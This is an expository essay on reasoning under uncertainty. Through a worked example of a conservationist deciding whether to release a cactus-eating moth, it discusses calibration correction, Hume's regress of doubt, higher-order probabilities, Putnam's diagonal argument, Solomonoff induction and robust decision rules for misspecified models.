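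Foster and Hart prove that a version of this correction works on any sequence of outcomes. Each time a forecaster states a probability, the corrector replaces it with how often the event happened when she stated that probability before. In the long run, the corrected forecasts' Brier score will be no worse than her refinement score, so the correction removes the penalty for her miscalibration and keeps the benefit of her knowledge. If the conservationist's frequencies stayed the same, her score would improve from 0.214 to about 0.194.

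That guarantee covers the average over a long sequence, so a particular correction can still make a forecast worse. Suppose 20 of her 30 forecasts at 0.6 were for dry sites, where 4 insects survived, and 10 were for wet sites, where 8 survived. The survival rate was 0.4 overall, 0.2 at dry sites and 0.8 at wet ones. If her next release is at a wet site, the correction lowers her forecast from 0.6 to 0.4, although the best estimate is 0.8. Dawid warned more generally that a forecaster who corrects her overall record may still be miscalibrated on particular selections of cases.

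She could use only the wet sites, but then she has only ten forecasts. If she also required the same insect and the same season, she might have one or none. If she had one and it had failed, going by it alone would mean replacing 0.6 with 0, which is absurd. She has to balance having enough past cases against having similar ones, but she can't learn from the record alone which similarities matter, and she may not have thought of the one that does.

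Correcting credences one at a time can also make them inconsistent. Suppose she is unsure what the main threat to the moths is, and gives 0.6 to birds, 0.2 to wasps and 0.2 to something else. If her record for survival forecasts applied here, the corrected figures would be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.8. She could rescale them to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but they would no longer match the frequencies in her record.

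Ranges are harder to correct because the size of the error varies with the confidence level. The 95% ranges for differences between measurements of physical constants would have to be about 3.7 times as wide to contain 95% of the differences. Widening the 68% ranges by the same factor would make them too wide, as they would then contain between 86% and 92% of the differences. In a discussion of *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), one commenter doubts that any mathematical fix for people's overconfident ranges works consistently, and thinks changing how people make their estimates might help more.

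Correction is least useful for the extreme probabilities that matter most when a mistake could be disastrous. Suppose the conservationist has said 100 times that she was 99.9% sure a release would not harm native plants, and has been right every time. If such claims were true only 97% of the time, she would still have had about a 5% chance of a perfect record. With a 3% risk of harm, the release would still be worthwhile if the damage were 1,000, but a terrible mistake if it were 56,000.

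## Can a probability distribution over one's own errors settle the matter?

If the conservationist can't tell whether the risk to native plants is 0.1% or 3%, she could assign a probability to each figure. If she considers them equally likely, the risk averages 1.55%. Damage worth 56,000 would mean an expected loss of 868, against an expected gain of 56 from the release, so she would keep pulling up the cactus by hand.

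The even odds are higher-order probabilities. They settle her choice, but they may be wrong too. If she assigns a probability to their being wrong, she can doubt that figure as well, and it is unclear where she should stop or how much of her original belief would be left. A separate problem is that she can assign probabilities only to errors she has thought of, however many layers she adds.

### Hume's doubts about doubts

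David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that anyone who followed reason strictly would end up believing nothing. People make mistakes even in arithmetic, so after reaching an answer they should consider how often they have been wrong before and lower their confidence accordingly. But their estimate of how often they go wrong may also be mistaken, and Hume thought this must lower their confidence again. He concluded that repeating this endlessly would leave no belief at all, though he thought human nature prevents this from happening.

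Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, explains that for Hume, zero confidence means having no opinion, not being certain that the answer is wrong. On this reading, someone who has been right 95 times and wrong 5 starts with a confidence of (95 − 5)/100, or 0.9, and Hume expects further doubts to reduce it to 0.

Later writers worried that an endless series would have no definite result. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, quote Savage's warning that once statisticians allow second-order probabilities, an endless hierarchy "seems inescapable" and is very hard to interpret. They also discuss the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who imagined someone who could say only that there is a 0.9 probability that there is a 0.9 probability, and so on, that a claim is true. Rescher thought this person would know effectively nothing about the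 claim.

### What an endless series adds up to

A quantity can shrink forever without reaching zero. If someone's confidence falls by 0.1, then by 0.05, then by 0.025 and so on, the total fall never exceeds 0.2. Atkinson and Peijnenburg find a more important gap in Hume's argument, which leaves out the chance of being right even when one's reasoning is faulty.

Suppose the conservationist has calculated how many moths her site needs. If her check of the arithmetic was sound, the answer is right with probability 0.99. If the check was unsound, the answer still has a 0.04 chance of being right, because mistakes sometimes cancel out. The overall probability is therefore

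P(right) = 0.99 × P(sound) + 0.04 × P(unsound) = 0.04 + 0.95 × P(sound).

She then asks whether her check was sound, which depends in the same way on whether her assessment of the check was sound. Suppose that the same two numbers, which Atkinson and Peijnenburg use in one of their examples, apply at every level. If she left out the 0.04, she would multiply 0.99 by itself repeatedly, and the result would be 0.37 after 100 levels and would approach zero, as Hume expected. With the 0.04 included, the probability settles at 0.8, since 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.8.

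The probability she gives the top level hardly matters if the series is long enough.

| Levels | Answer is right if the top level is certainly sound | Answer is right if the top level has a 0.5 chance of being sound | Answer is right if the top level is certainly unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
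| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Each level multiplies the influence of the one above it by 0.95, the difference between 0.99 and 0.04. After n levels, the top level's influence is 0.95^n of its original size, or about 0.006 when n is 100. She can therefore stop once the remaining levels could not change the answer enough to matter.

In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg prove that the same formula applies to probabilities of probabilities. Their earlier paper *A Consistent Set of Infinite-Order Probabilities* (2013) argues that an endless hierarchy of these is consistent, using a model of coin-making machines. Suppose one machine makes coins that land heads 99% of the time and another makes coins that land heads 4% of the time. An assistant mixes their coins in a pile and draws one. A coin from a second pair of machines determines the proportions of the mixture. If that coin has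 a 99% chance of heads, 99% of the pile comes from the first machine, and the drawn coin lands heads with probability 0.9805. The formula gives the same value for two levels with a sound top level. One can add further pairs of machines without limit, and the chance of heads approaches 0.8.

The result has exceptions. If an answer were certain to be right when the check was sound and certain to be wrong when the check was unsound, and the same held at every level, the top level would keep all its influence. More generally, its influence can persist if the links between levels approach such certainty quickly enough.

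Rescher's example doesn't give the probability of the claim at each level if the level above is false. If this is 0.3, the claim has a probability of 0.75 in the limit, and the calculation is within 0.00001 of that after 20 levels. The limit would be 0.5 if the missing probability were 0.1, and about 0.86 if it were 0.6. Rescher was therefore wrong that an endless series can't determine a probability, though his own description of the series doesn't include enough information to determine one.

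The limit in the conservationist's case also depends on the conditional probabilities. It would fall from 0.80 to 0.67 if 0.99 became 0.98 at every level, and rise to 0.98 if 0.99 became 0.999. The proof removes the need for certainty at the top of the series, but only for someone who already has the conditional probabilities. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that these probabilities come from experience, and that anyone who questions them can support them with further chains of the same kind. Those chains keep the numbers from shrinking to zero, but they do not help someone who has no basis for the 0.04.

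### Must one keep doubting?

William Morris, one of Hume's defenders, argues that it is dogmatic to assess one's own reliability once and then stop, unless that assessment is infallible. Millican replies that reason does not oblige anyone to make another assessment without information to base it on.

In his example, someone solves a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong. This person has solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, so insurance against a mistake is worth $50. Now suppose the person has often estimated this kind of reliability before, and the estimates were always three percentage points too high. It would then make sense to lower 95% to 92% and pay up to $80. But the lower figure gives no reason to prefer a different solution to the equation. Correcting the estimate again would require a record of how accurate the person's past corrections were,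 which hardly anyone has.

Millican adds that Hume's argument conflicts with its own starting point. Hume begins by telling people to judge their reasoning by its record of success, and following that advice can't lead a person with a 92% success rate to lose all confidence. People are also worse at reflecting abstractly on their own abilities than at practised tasks such as solving equations, so the higher levels don't deserve more trust than the lower ones.

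Doubt doesn't always have to reduce confidence. In *Skepticism about Reasoning*, Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012) point out that a person's errors could lie in either direction. Suppose the conservationist lowers a forecast of 0.9 to 0.7 because of her poor record, and then learns that her assistant sometimes recorded living insects as dead. Her doubt about the record should move her back towards 0.9. Roush and colleagues argue that an endless series of such reflections could destroy a belief, weaken it, strengthen it, or make the person's confidence rise and fall forever. Which of these happens depends on the facts of the case as well as on logic.

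These replies answer Hume's claim that reason requires people to doubt until they believe nothing. Millican's seems the most useful in practice, because the conservationist can apply it by looking for evidence about her mistakes instead of inventing probabilities for them. She may still be wrong where she has no record.

### Averaging over errors that are on the list

Suppose she now considers that her usual 0.6 may be too high. She gives a 70% chance that the right figure is 0.4 and a 30% chance that it is 0.6. Her overall credence that the moth would eat the cactus is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the release has an expected utility of about 41. She still has an ordinary probability distribution over the two columns she started with.

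The same happens with any number of layers. If she gives weights w₁, w₂ and so on to probability models P₁, P₂ and so on, the overall probability of an outcome x is

P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

If she is unsure of the weights, she can average those too. The two biologists' models gave the moth a 0.3 and a 0.8 chance of success. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that the models should be weighted equally and a 30% chance that the first should get a weight of only 0.2. The first model's average weight is then 0.41 and the second's is 0.59, so the probability of success is about 0.6. This final figure doesn't show how many layers of averaging she used.

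In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl considers two-stage lotteries, in which nature first picks a probability distribution and then an outcome from it. He says that no observation can distinguish such a lottery from an equivalent one-stage lottery, and that a rational person would bet on a single outcome the same way in both. His example is a coin minted in a gambler's basement, which has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. Anyone betting on the next toss should treat heads as having a probability of 0.5.

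The equivalent one-stage model has to cover whole series of tosses. The gambler's coin has a 0.252 probability of landing heads twice in a row, compared with 0.25 for a coin known to be fair, because the first head is slight evidence of a bias towards heads. But the model is still a single distribution over series of tosses.

Higher-order probabilities can describe how easily a probability could change with new evidence. Pearl imagines a faulty machine that makes 49% of its coins with two heads, 49% with two tails and the rest fair. Before the first toss, the probability of heads is 0.5, but a single head would raise it to 0.99. If the next toss lands tails, the coin must be fair, and the probability returns to 0.5 and stays there. On Pearl's account, having little confidence in the first 0.5 means expecting that it could easily change. An ordinary probability model already contains this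 information, so he sees no need for a separate theory of higher-order probabilities.

This averaging does not add outcomes that every model leaves out. If no version of the gambler's coin can land on its edge, the average gives that outcome a probability of zero. If both biologists' models describe only the cactus, no weighting of them yields a probability that the moth will eat native plants. The conservationist could add a catch-all for errors she has not thought of, but she would still not know its likelihood.

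The endless series has the same limitation. Her list looks complete because every check is either "sound" or "unsound", but to justify the 0.04 she needs to know how often her answer would be right under every fault that could make a check unsound. She might be unsure whether the 0.99 should be 0.95 at every level, which would lower the limit from 0.80 to 0.44. At even odds, the two limits average 0.62. This average accounts for an error she could describe, but she still has no information about the faults missing from her list.

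### A pattern for every rule to miss

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against one version of the idea that one can avoid these gaps by starting with a list so large that nothing is missing. His target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, presents the argument as a proof that no single rule can meet two reasonable conditions: that it eventually learns any pattern a computer program could generate, and that a computer program can carry it out.

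Suppose that someone has written a program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s. After each digit, it calculates the probability that the next one will be 1. To find a sequence that it can't learn, run the program and do the opposite of what it predicts:

1. Calculate its probability that the next digit is 1.
2. If this is more than 0.5, write 0. Otherwise, write 1.
3. Add the new digit to the data and repeat.

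A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above 0.5, so it never learns the pattern.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After N digits, n of them 1s, it gives a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 2) that the next digit is 1. Suppose the next digit is 1 whenever this probability is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The probability starts at 0.5, so the first digit is 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the second digit is 0. That returns it to 0.5, and the sequence alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The pattern is easy to continue, but Laplace's rule never predicts it better than a coin toss would.

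The rule is easy to repair by adding the hypothesis that the digits alternate. But if the improved rule is also computable, the same three steps produce another sequence that it can't learn, and this remains true however many times one repeats the repair.

The predictor gives the first n digits of the sequence a probability of at most 1/2^n, so it gives the complete sequence a probability of zero. An agent who uses it is thus certain that she will never see a particular sequence that a program could print. Unlike Oakes's proof about calibration, the argument doesn't require an opponent who watches the forecaster, because the whole sequence is fixed once the predictor is written. The argument does not show that anyone is likely to meet such a sequence.

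Putnam thought that scientists could escape the problem by considering new theories as people propose them and accepting the first that fits the data. If someone proposes the true computable hypothesis, this method will eventually accept it and keep it. Sterkenburg objects that the method then depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. If one builds a computable supply into the method, Putnam's argument applies to it too. If outside help is allowed, a Bayesian can also use it by adding the proposed hypotheses to her list. This seems right, and it means the advantage comes from the new hypotheses rather than from a different way of weighing them.

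### Solomonoff's mixture and its price

A year after Putnam's paper, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed several methods for predicting any computable pattern. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains how these methods avoid Putnam's argument and the drawbacks of doing so.

The simplest method uses a mixture of all the computable hypotheses. A hypothesis is computable if a program can calculate the probability it assigns to any finite run of digits. There are infinitely many such hypotheses, but one can number them because there are only as many as there are programs. The mixture gives each a positive weight, with the weights adding up to no more than 1, and uses these weights to average their probabilities.

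Suppose one hypothesis predicts every digit correctly and has a weight of 1/1,000. The mixture gives any run of digits at least 1/1,000 of the probability that this hypothesis gives it. The mixture can give the correct next digit a probability of 0.5 or less at most nine times, because a tenth would bring the product of its forecasts below 1/1,000. Laplace's rule does this forever on the alternating sequence. The hypotheses can also involve chance, such as a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and the mixture's forecasts then approach the true probabilities with probability 1.

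Putnam's argument shows that no computable rule can meet the condition this mixture meets, so no program can calculate the mixture. The difficulty lies in making the list, because some programs stop producing digits but run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance.

The version now usually named after Solomonoff, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, includes programs that may get stuck instead of trying to remove them. If a program may get stuck after printing "01", the probabilities of "010" and "011" add up to less than the probability of "01", and the difference is the chance that no further digit appears. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semi-measure. A program can list all the semi-measures that arise in this way, and their mixture is also one of them. This mixture gives every run of digits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any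 other member of the class gives it. Putnam's argument rules out such a member among the ordinary computable hypotheses, so the larger class escapes the argument in this sense.

The drawback is that a program can only approximate the mixture's probabilities from below. As it runs more programs for longer, it finds more ways the data could have arisen, so its estimate rises towards the true value. It can't in general compute how far below that value the estimate still is.

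Predictions are even harder to compute. The probability of the next digit is the probability of the data plus that digit, divided by the probability of the data alone. The estimates of both probabilities keep rising, so their ratio can move up or down. The ratio eventually settles, but no program can determine in general when it is close to its final value. Sterkenburg uses another argument like Putnam's to prove that a program can't even approach these predictions steadily from below. He concludes that the escape works for the semi-measures but not for the predictions people want from them.

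Anyone using the mixture has to stop calculating at some point and act on the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable rule, and Putnam's three steps again produce a pattern that it can't learn. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues more generally that no computable approximation keeps the mixture's long-run behaviour. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, and for any particular data, switching languages can change the probabilities by any factor.

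Even the ideal mixture covers only sources that a program could imitate, and nobody has shown that nature is limited to these. More powerful methods of calculation would not help, because Putnam's steps produce, for any predictor, a sequence that it fails to predict. If the predictor learns every computable pattern, as the mixture does, that sequence is not computable. The mixture also predicts only the digits it receives. If the conservationist's digits record what happens to the cactus, she could have a perfect forecast of them and still learn nothing about the native plants.

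### One distribution at a time

The probabilities in a possibility space add up to 1 whether or not the space is complete. The conservationist's credences of 0.6 and 0.4 did so even though her table left out damage to native plants. She therefore can't treat the total as evidence that nothing is missing. If she adds a column headed "my table is incomplete", the credences in the new table will also add up to 1, and she can again ask whether anything is missing.

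An agent's list of possibilities may still be complete. If she put 90 balls in an urn herself and counted the colours, she has excellent reason to think she knows what she could draw. But that reason comes from how she filled the urn, not from her probabilities, since she could have written down the same ones without looking inside.

An agent can therefore hold a single distribution at any time, but she can't use it to show that it leaves nothing out. Whatever distribution she holds, she may later have good reason to replace it in some way other than by conditionalising. Dawid's theorem has a similar limitation, since a coherent forecaster's certainty that she will be calibrated comes from the same credences whose calibration is at issue.

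The essay *Reflective Bayesianism* distinguishes using a distribution from endorsing it. It compares this with axiom systems such as set theory, which can't prove their own consistency if they are consistent, although the people who use them believe they are. The comparison is only an analogy, because the problem with a list of possibilities doesn't depend on any deep theorem of logic.

An agent has a reason to endorse her own distribution, because by her own credences any other distribution she could write out in full would have a worse expected score. The essay argues that she can still think a distribution is better than hers without knowing what it contains. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that a large number is prime. If she always says 0.5 in such cases, her Brier score will be 0.25, while a program that correctly tests for primes will score 0. She should prefer the program's answer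 to her own before she knows what it is, and if she could carry out the same steps in her head, she would improve her credence without observing anything new.

An orthodox Bayesian can accept all this and reply that people still have to choose. The conservationist will either release the moth or not, and if she makes enough choices and they satisfy Savage's axioms, they will fit a single probability distribution. She may call her 0.6 provisional, but she still has to decide how much to pay for a bet whose value depends on it. In Pearl's coin example, the gambler is unsure of the coin's bias but still prices the bet at 50 cents.

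The orthodox Bayesian can also deny that a distribution needs a guarantee. Sterkenburg describes a widely held view, going back to Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, that rationality requires coherent credences and conditionalising but does not dictate the prior. The prior expresses assumptions about what the world is like, which nobody can justify absolutely. Every method of learning needs such assumptions and will fail where they are false, so it would be unfair to reject Bayesianism for lacking a guarantee that no other method can provide.

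This is a good defence of acting on one distribution, but choices reveal less than it suggests. If the original table describes how the conservationist sees the decision, releasing the moth shows only that her credence in success is above 1/11. More choices would narrow the range, but only for events she has considered. And the usual choices about Ellsberg's urn do not reveal a single distribution.

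The defence also gives her no reason to stop looking for what she has missed. Suppose an ecologist offers to search for consequences of the release that are not in her table. If she relied only on her current distribution, she would pay nothing for the search, because it assigns no probability to a finding that would change her decision. Yet only this search could show her what would happen to the native plants.

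## Which decision rules guard against every model being wrong?

The conservationist could also keep her models and change how she uses them to choose. If she maximizes expected utility, she treats a model's probabilities as correct. Economists have developed other rules, partly borrowed from control engineering, under which she would also consider how an act would do if those probabilities were wrong.

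### Choosing by the worst model

Maxmin expected utility goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms in 1989. The agent starts with a set C of probability functions instead of a single one. She values an act f at its lowest expected utility in the set, and chooses the act with the highest value:

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

Here E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of f according to p.

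The rule recommends the usual choices about Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. It recommends betting on red rather than black, because red wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn's composition, while black might have no chance. It also recommends betting on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow", because the first wins with probability 2/3 and the second might win with probability only 1/3. These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that if two acts have the same outcome in some event, changing that shared outcome never reverses the agent's preference between them. Adding a prize for yellow to both bets in the first pair produces the second pair and reverses the preference.

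The two biologists' models put the moth's chance of success at 0.3 and 0.8, which makes the release worth 23 and 78 respectively. Maxmin uses the lower value, 23, so the conservationist goes ahead. The rule doesn't protect her if the real chance is 0.05 and the release is worth −4.5, because 0.05 is not in her set. As Formenti points out, maxmin treats all the probability functions in the set equally and excludes all others.

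### The multiplier rule

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule that excludes less. The agent has one reference model q, but she considers every probability function p over the same states, with a penalty for its distance from q:

V(f) = min over all p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ × KL(p‖q) }

The penalty raises the total, so a probability function far from q affects the minimum only if the act does much worse under it. The positive number λ sets the size of the penalty. A smaller λ means a greater fear that q is wrong.

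The agent doesn't have to search through every p, because the minimum has a simple formula that uses only q:

V(f) = −λ ln E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)]

Suppose an act is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −200 with probability 0.01, so its expected utility is 7.9. If λ is 100, the average of exp(−u/λ) is 0.99 × e^(−0.1) + 0.01 × e^2, or about 0.970. Multiplying the natural logarithm of that average, about −0.031, by −λ gives a value of 3.1. The table shows which probability of the loss produces the minimum.

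| λ | Probability of the loss at the minimum | Expected utility at that probability | Penalty | Value of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no fear) | 1% | 7.9 | 0 | 7.9 |
| 200 | 2.8% | 4.1 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 7.6% | −6.0 | 9.1 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 40% | −74.5 | 59.3 | −15.2 |

A sure 5 is worth 5 for any λ, since changing the probabilities can't affect it. The agent therefore prefers the risky act when λ is 200 and the sure 5 when λ is 100. She switches when λ is about 134.

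The rule becomes more cautious as the stakes rise. If both outcomes were a tenth as large, a λ of 100 would reduce the act's value by only 3%, from 0.79 to 0.77, compared with 61% in the original example. This seems sensible, but it means λ has no natural value. The agent has to choose it for the stakes she faces, and her choice can determine which act she takes.

### Structured models and a protective belt

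Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, combine the two rules. The agent has a set Q of "structured" models, which she has scientific reasons to take seriously, but she fears that none of them is correct. Every other probability function over the same states is an "unstructured" model. She has no particular reason to believe in any of these, and uses them only to represent ways in which the structured models might be wrong. Her criterion is

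V(f) = min over all p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

where c(p, q) measures the distance between p and q and is zero only if they are the same. Structured models carry no penalty, and unstructured ones carry a penalty that depends on their distance from the nearest structured model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe the unstructured models as a "protective belt".

If c is λ times the KL divergence, the agent can calculate the act's multiplier value for each structured model and take the lowest. The table shows this calculation for the moth release.

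| λ | Value using the 0.3 model | Value using the 0.8 model | Value under the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 23 | 78 | 23 |
| 100 | 12.3 | 66.3 | 12.3 |
| 20 | −2.9 | 21.9 | −2.9 |

Carrying on by hand is worth 0, so the conservationist releases the moth unless λ is below about 29. She considers the possibility that the chance of success is only 0.05, which would make release worth −4.5 before the penalty is added. When λ is 100, the penalty is 20 and the total is 15.5, so this possibility doesn't change her decision. When λ is 20, the penalty is only 4 and the total is −0.5, so she carries on by hand.

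Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from axioms about two rankings. One contains only the preferences the agent could defend to others. It places one act above another only if the first does at least as well on every structured model, after allowing for errors in that model. This ranking is often incomplete. When λ is 20, for example, releasing the moth does better than not releasing it on one of the two biologists' models and worse on the other. The agent uses the second ranking to choose, so it has to be complete.

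Two of the axioms connect the rankings. Consistency requires her choices to follow the defensible ranking wherever it gives an answer. Caution requires her to take a sure outcome over an uncertain act unless the defensible ranking favours the act. Caution makes her use the lowest value, and it is the more debatable axiom. In the moth decision, it favours carrying on by hand because the result is certain, even though that result is a thriving cactus.

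When the penalty weight λ is infinite, the criterion makes no allowance for error in the models and becomes maxmin. On this account, someone who uses maxmin either believes that one of her models is right or knows that they may all be wrong and ignores that possibility.

The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider a penalty based on squared differences between probabilities. With this penalty, the value of many acts, including the one worth 10 or −200, is their expected utility minus the variance of their utilities divided by 2λ. With a λ of 100, that act is worth 5.7 instead of 3.1, so the agent prefers it to the sure 5. The main axioms allow both penalties.

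In an earlier version of the paper, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) proved that with a fixed penalty, adding structured models can never raise the value of the best available act, and may lower it, because the agent has more models to worry about. But they acknowledge that a larger set may also give her less reason to fear that she has missed the truth. She might then raise λ, which could make the best act more valuable.

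### Averaging the models

An agent who rejects caution can average the values from the structured models instead of taking the lowest. If the conservationist gives the biologists equal weight and λ is 20, the release is worth (−2.9 + 21.9)/2 = 9.5, and she goes ahead. Averaging also makes it easier to learn, because she can shift the weights gradually in response to evidence. Under the worst-case version, evidence changes the value only if it leads her to drop a model or revise the penalty.

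Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest treating each model's weight as the agent's credence that that model is the best approximation to the truth. If a single model in her set is the best approximation, these credences can add up to 1 even though every model is wrong. This is a good answer to the objection that weighting false models is incoherent, and it is consistent with Berk's theorem.

In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, Van Oosten and Wang (2026) show that averaging values that already allow for misspecification can make an agent prefer ambiguity. Their result is for a rule closely related to the multiplier rule, but the same thing happens under the multiplier rule itself. When λ is 100, averaging the values from the two biologists' models gives (12.3 + 66.3)/2 = 39.3. If a single model gave the moth a 0.55 chance, the average of 0.3 and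 0.8, the release would be worth only 35.7. The conservationist would therefore value the release more when she is unsure which of two models is right than when she has one model with the same overall probability.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret the same inequality as a dislike of hybrid models, which may have less scientific support than the models they mix. That reading is reasonable if 0.55 is just an average that nobody believes, but less convincing if a third biologist has good evidence for it.

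Van Oosten and Wang separate three things: how uncertain the agent is about which model is right, how much she dislikes that uncertainty, and how much she fears that all the models are wrong. Bayesian updating changes the first. Her dislike of this uncertainty determines a set of mixtures of her models, and she evaluates each act by the mixture that is worst for it. To allow for all the models being wrong, she also considers every probability function within a KL divergence of ε from each mixture.

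Under certain conditions, the agent provably will not underestimate her losses in the long run if ε is at least the divergence between the truth and the closest model. For example, the agent who mistook a fair coin for one that lands heads 60% of the time would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads. Her model's divergence from the truth was about 0.020. If she sets ε at 0.020, she will pay at most 50 cents. If she sets it at 0.01, she will pay up to 53 cents and still lose an average of 3 cents per ticket at that price. To rely on the guarantee, she has to know how wrong her best model might be, which she was unsure of.

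### Why these rules can't protect against missing states

The KL divergence from q to p is infinite if p gives positive probability to a state to which q gives zero probability. Such a p can never produce the minimum, however terrible the state is. The short formula for the multiplier rule gives the same result because it weights each state's contribution by its probability under q.

Suppose the act worth 10 or −200 could also lead to an outcome worth −1,000. If λ is 100, the act's value depends heavily on the reference probability of this outcome.

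| Reference probability of the outcome worth −1,000 | Expected utility | Value when λ is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 | 3.1 |
| One in a million | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| One in 1,000 | 6.9 | −314 |

The rule provides strong protection against a disaster whose probability the agent has underestimated, but none against one to which she gives zero probability.

In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' theory, this limit follows from an axiom that the agent must be indifferent between two acts if they are certain to have the same result under every structured model. Without this axiom, the penalty for giving some probability to a state that every model rules out can be finite. Suppose the release is worth 56 if the moth leaves native plants alone and −1,000 if it damages them, and her only model implies that it will certainly leave them alone. If the penalty is 10,000 times the squared probability of damage,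 the expected value plus the penalty is lowest at a probability of about 5%, and the release is worth 28. If the penalty is 2,000 times the squared probability, the release is worth −83. She can now take the damage into account, but the result depends on a penalty that her model provides no basis for choosing.

Even this requires a column for damage to native plants. Formenti notes that the states in Savage's theory are supposed to cover everything relevant to the decision, and these rules keep that assumption. Every p, structured or unstructured, assigns probability only to states on the list. In the original moth table, the most fearful agent would value the release at −10, the worst outcome listed. She might refuse to release the moth, but only because it might fail to eat the cactus. The "unstructured" models therefore guard against wrong probabilities but not against missing states.

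### Misspecification in games

Formenti applies these rules to games, where players may have the wrong model of what their opponents will do. In one example, a player chooses between H and T. H gives her 1 if her opponent plays L and 0 if he plays R, while T always gives her 1/2. If he plays L half the time, both options have an expected payoff of 1/2, so she is willing to choose between them at random. This random choice is part of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

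Suppose she fears that her model of the opponent is wrong, and the penalty is the squared difference between the probability of L and 1/2. H is then worth only 1/4, because the minimum occurs when L has probability 0 and the penalty is 1/4. T is still worth 1/2. She is no longer indifferent between H and T, so this is no longer an equilibrium, even though her model of the opponent is correct.

Formenti defines a "robust Nash equilibrium" as one in which every action that players use remains optimal after they allow for misspecification. If the penalty is a KL divergence, every equilibrium in which each player chooses a single action with certainty is robust. A player who is certain of her opponent's action gives the opponent's other actions probability zero. As before, the rule ignores possibilities with zero probability, so allowing for misspecification doesn't change her choice.

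Earlier work found that when players can observe their own payoffs, populations more averse to ambiguity have more stable patterns of play, since fear of the unknown can keep people doing what they already do. Formenti shows that this does not hold in general for aversion to misspecification. It does hold if players can observe their payoffs and fear only errors that their observations could not have revealed.

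### Leaving some options unranked

An agent can also represent her beliefs by a set of probability functions without always judging each act by the function that gives it the lowest expected utility. Bradley defends such sets in a doctoral thesis on scientific uncertainty and decisions, and criticises the arguments that rational beliefs must fit a single probability function, including Dutch book arguments. On a simple version of this view, the agent prefers one act to another only if it has a higher expected utility on every function in her set.

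If the conservationist's set includes every chance of success from 0.05 to 0.8, the expected utility of the release ranges from −4.5 to 78, so she can't rank it against carrying on by hand, which is worth 0. This is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent, a grant worth 1 for carrying on by hand would make her prefer that to the release. In her case, the two options would still be unranked even with the grant.

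One objection is that she still has to act, and the set doesn't determine which option she should take. Another is that a series of permissible choices could leave her worse off. She could give up the grant to prepare for a release, then cancel the release and carry on by hand without the grant. Each change is between options she can't rank, but together they are certain to leave her worse off by 1. She can avoid this by considering her choices together as one plan, though she then has to remember what she has already given up.

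Choosing the set is harder. If it is narrow, it may leave out the true probability. If it includes every probability from 0 to 1, the release could be worth anything from −10 to 100, and the set no longer helps the agent decide. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, similarly warn that if we allow for too many ways a model could be wrong, we may have little useful to say about the decision. A penalty avoids a sharp boundary between the probabilities that count and those that don't, but the agent then has to choose λ. Either way, she has to judge how wrong her models could be.

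### Updating a set and infra-Bayesianism

Sets of probabilities also create a problem when the agent learns something, because she may abandon a plan she preferred beforehand. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn for a maxmin agent. If it is yellow, she wins a dollar. If not, she hears only that it isn't yellow, and can win a dollar by guessing whether it is red or black. Before the draw, she plans to guess black, because this plan wins with probability 2/3 whatever is in the urn, while planning to guess red might win with a probability of only 1/3. After hearing that the ball isn't yellow, she conditionalises every probability function in her set. Red's probability is now at least 1/3, but black's could be zero, so she guesses red instead.

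She can avoid this by still counting the expected winnings from a yellow ball under each function. If the urn has b black balls, that amount is (60 − b)/90 dollars. Guessing black adds b/90, for a total of 60/90 whatever b is. Guessing red adds 30/90, for a total that could be as low as 30/90. Guessing black has the higher minimum, so she keeps to her plan.

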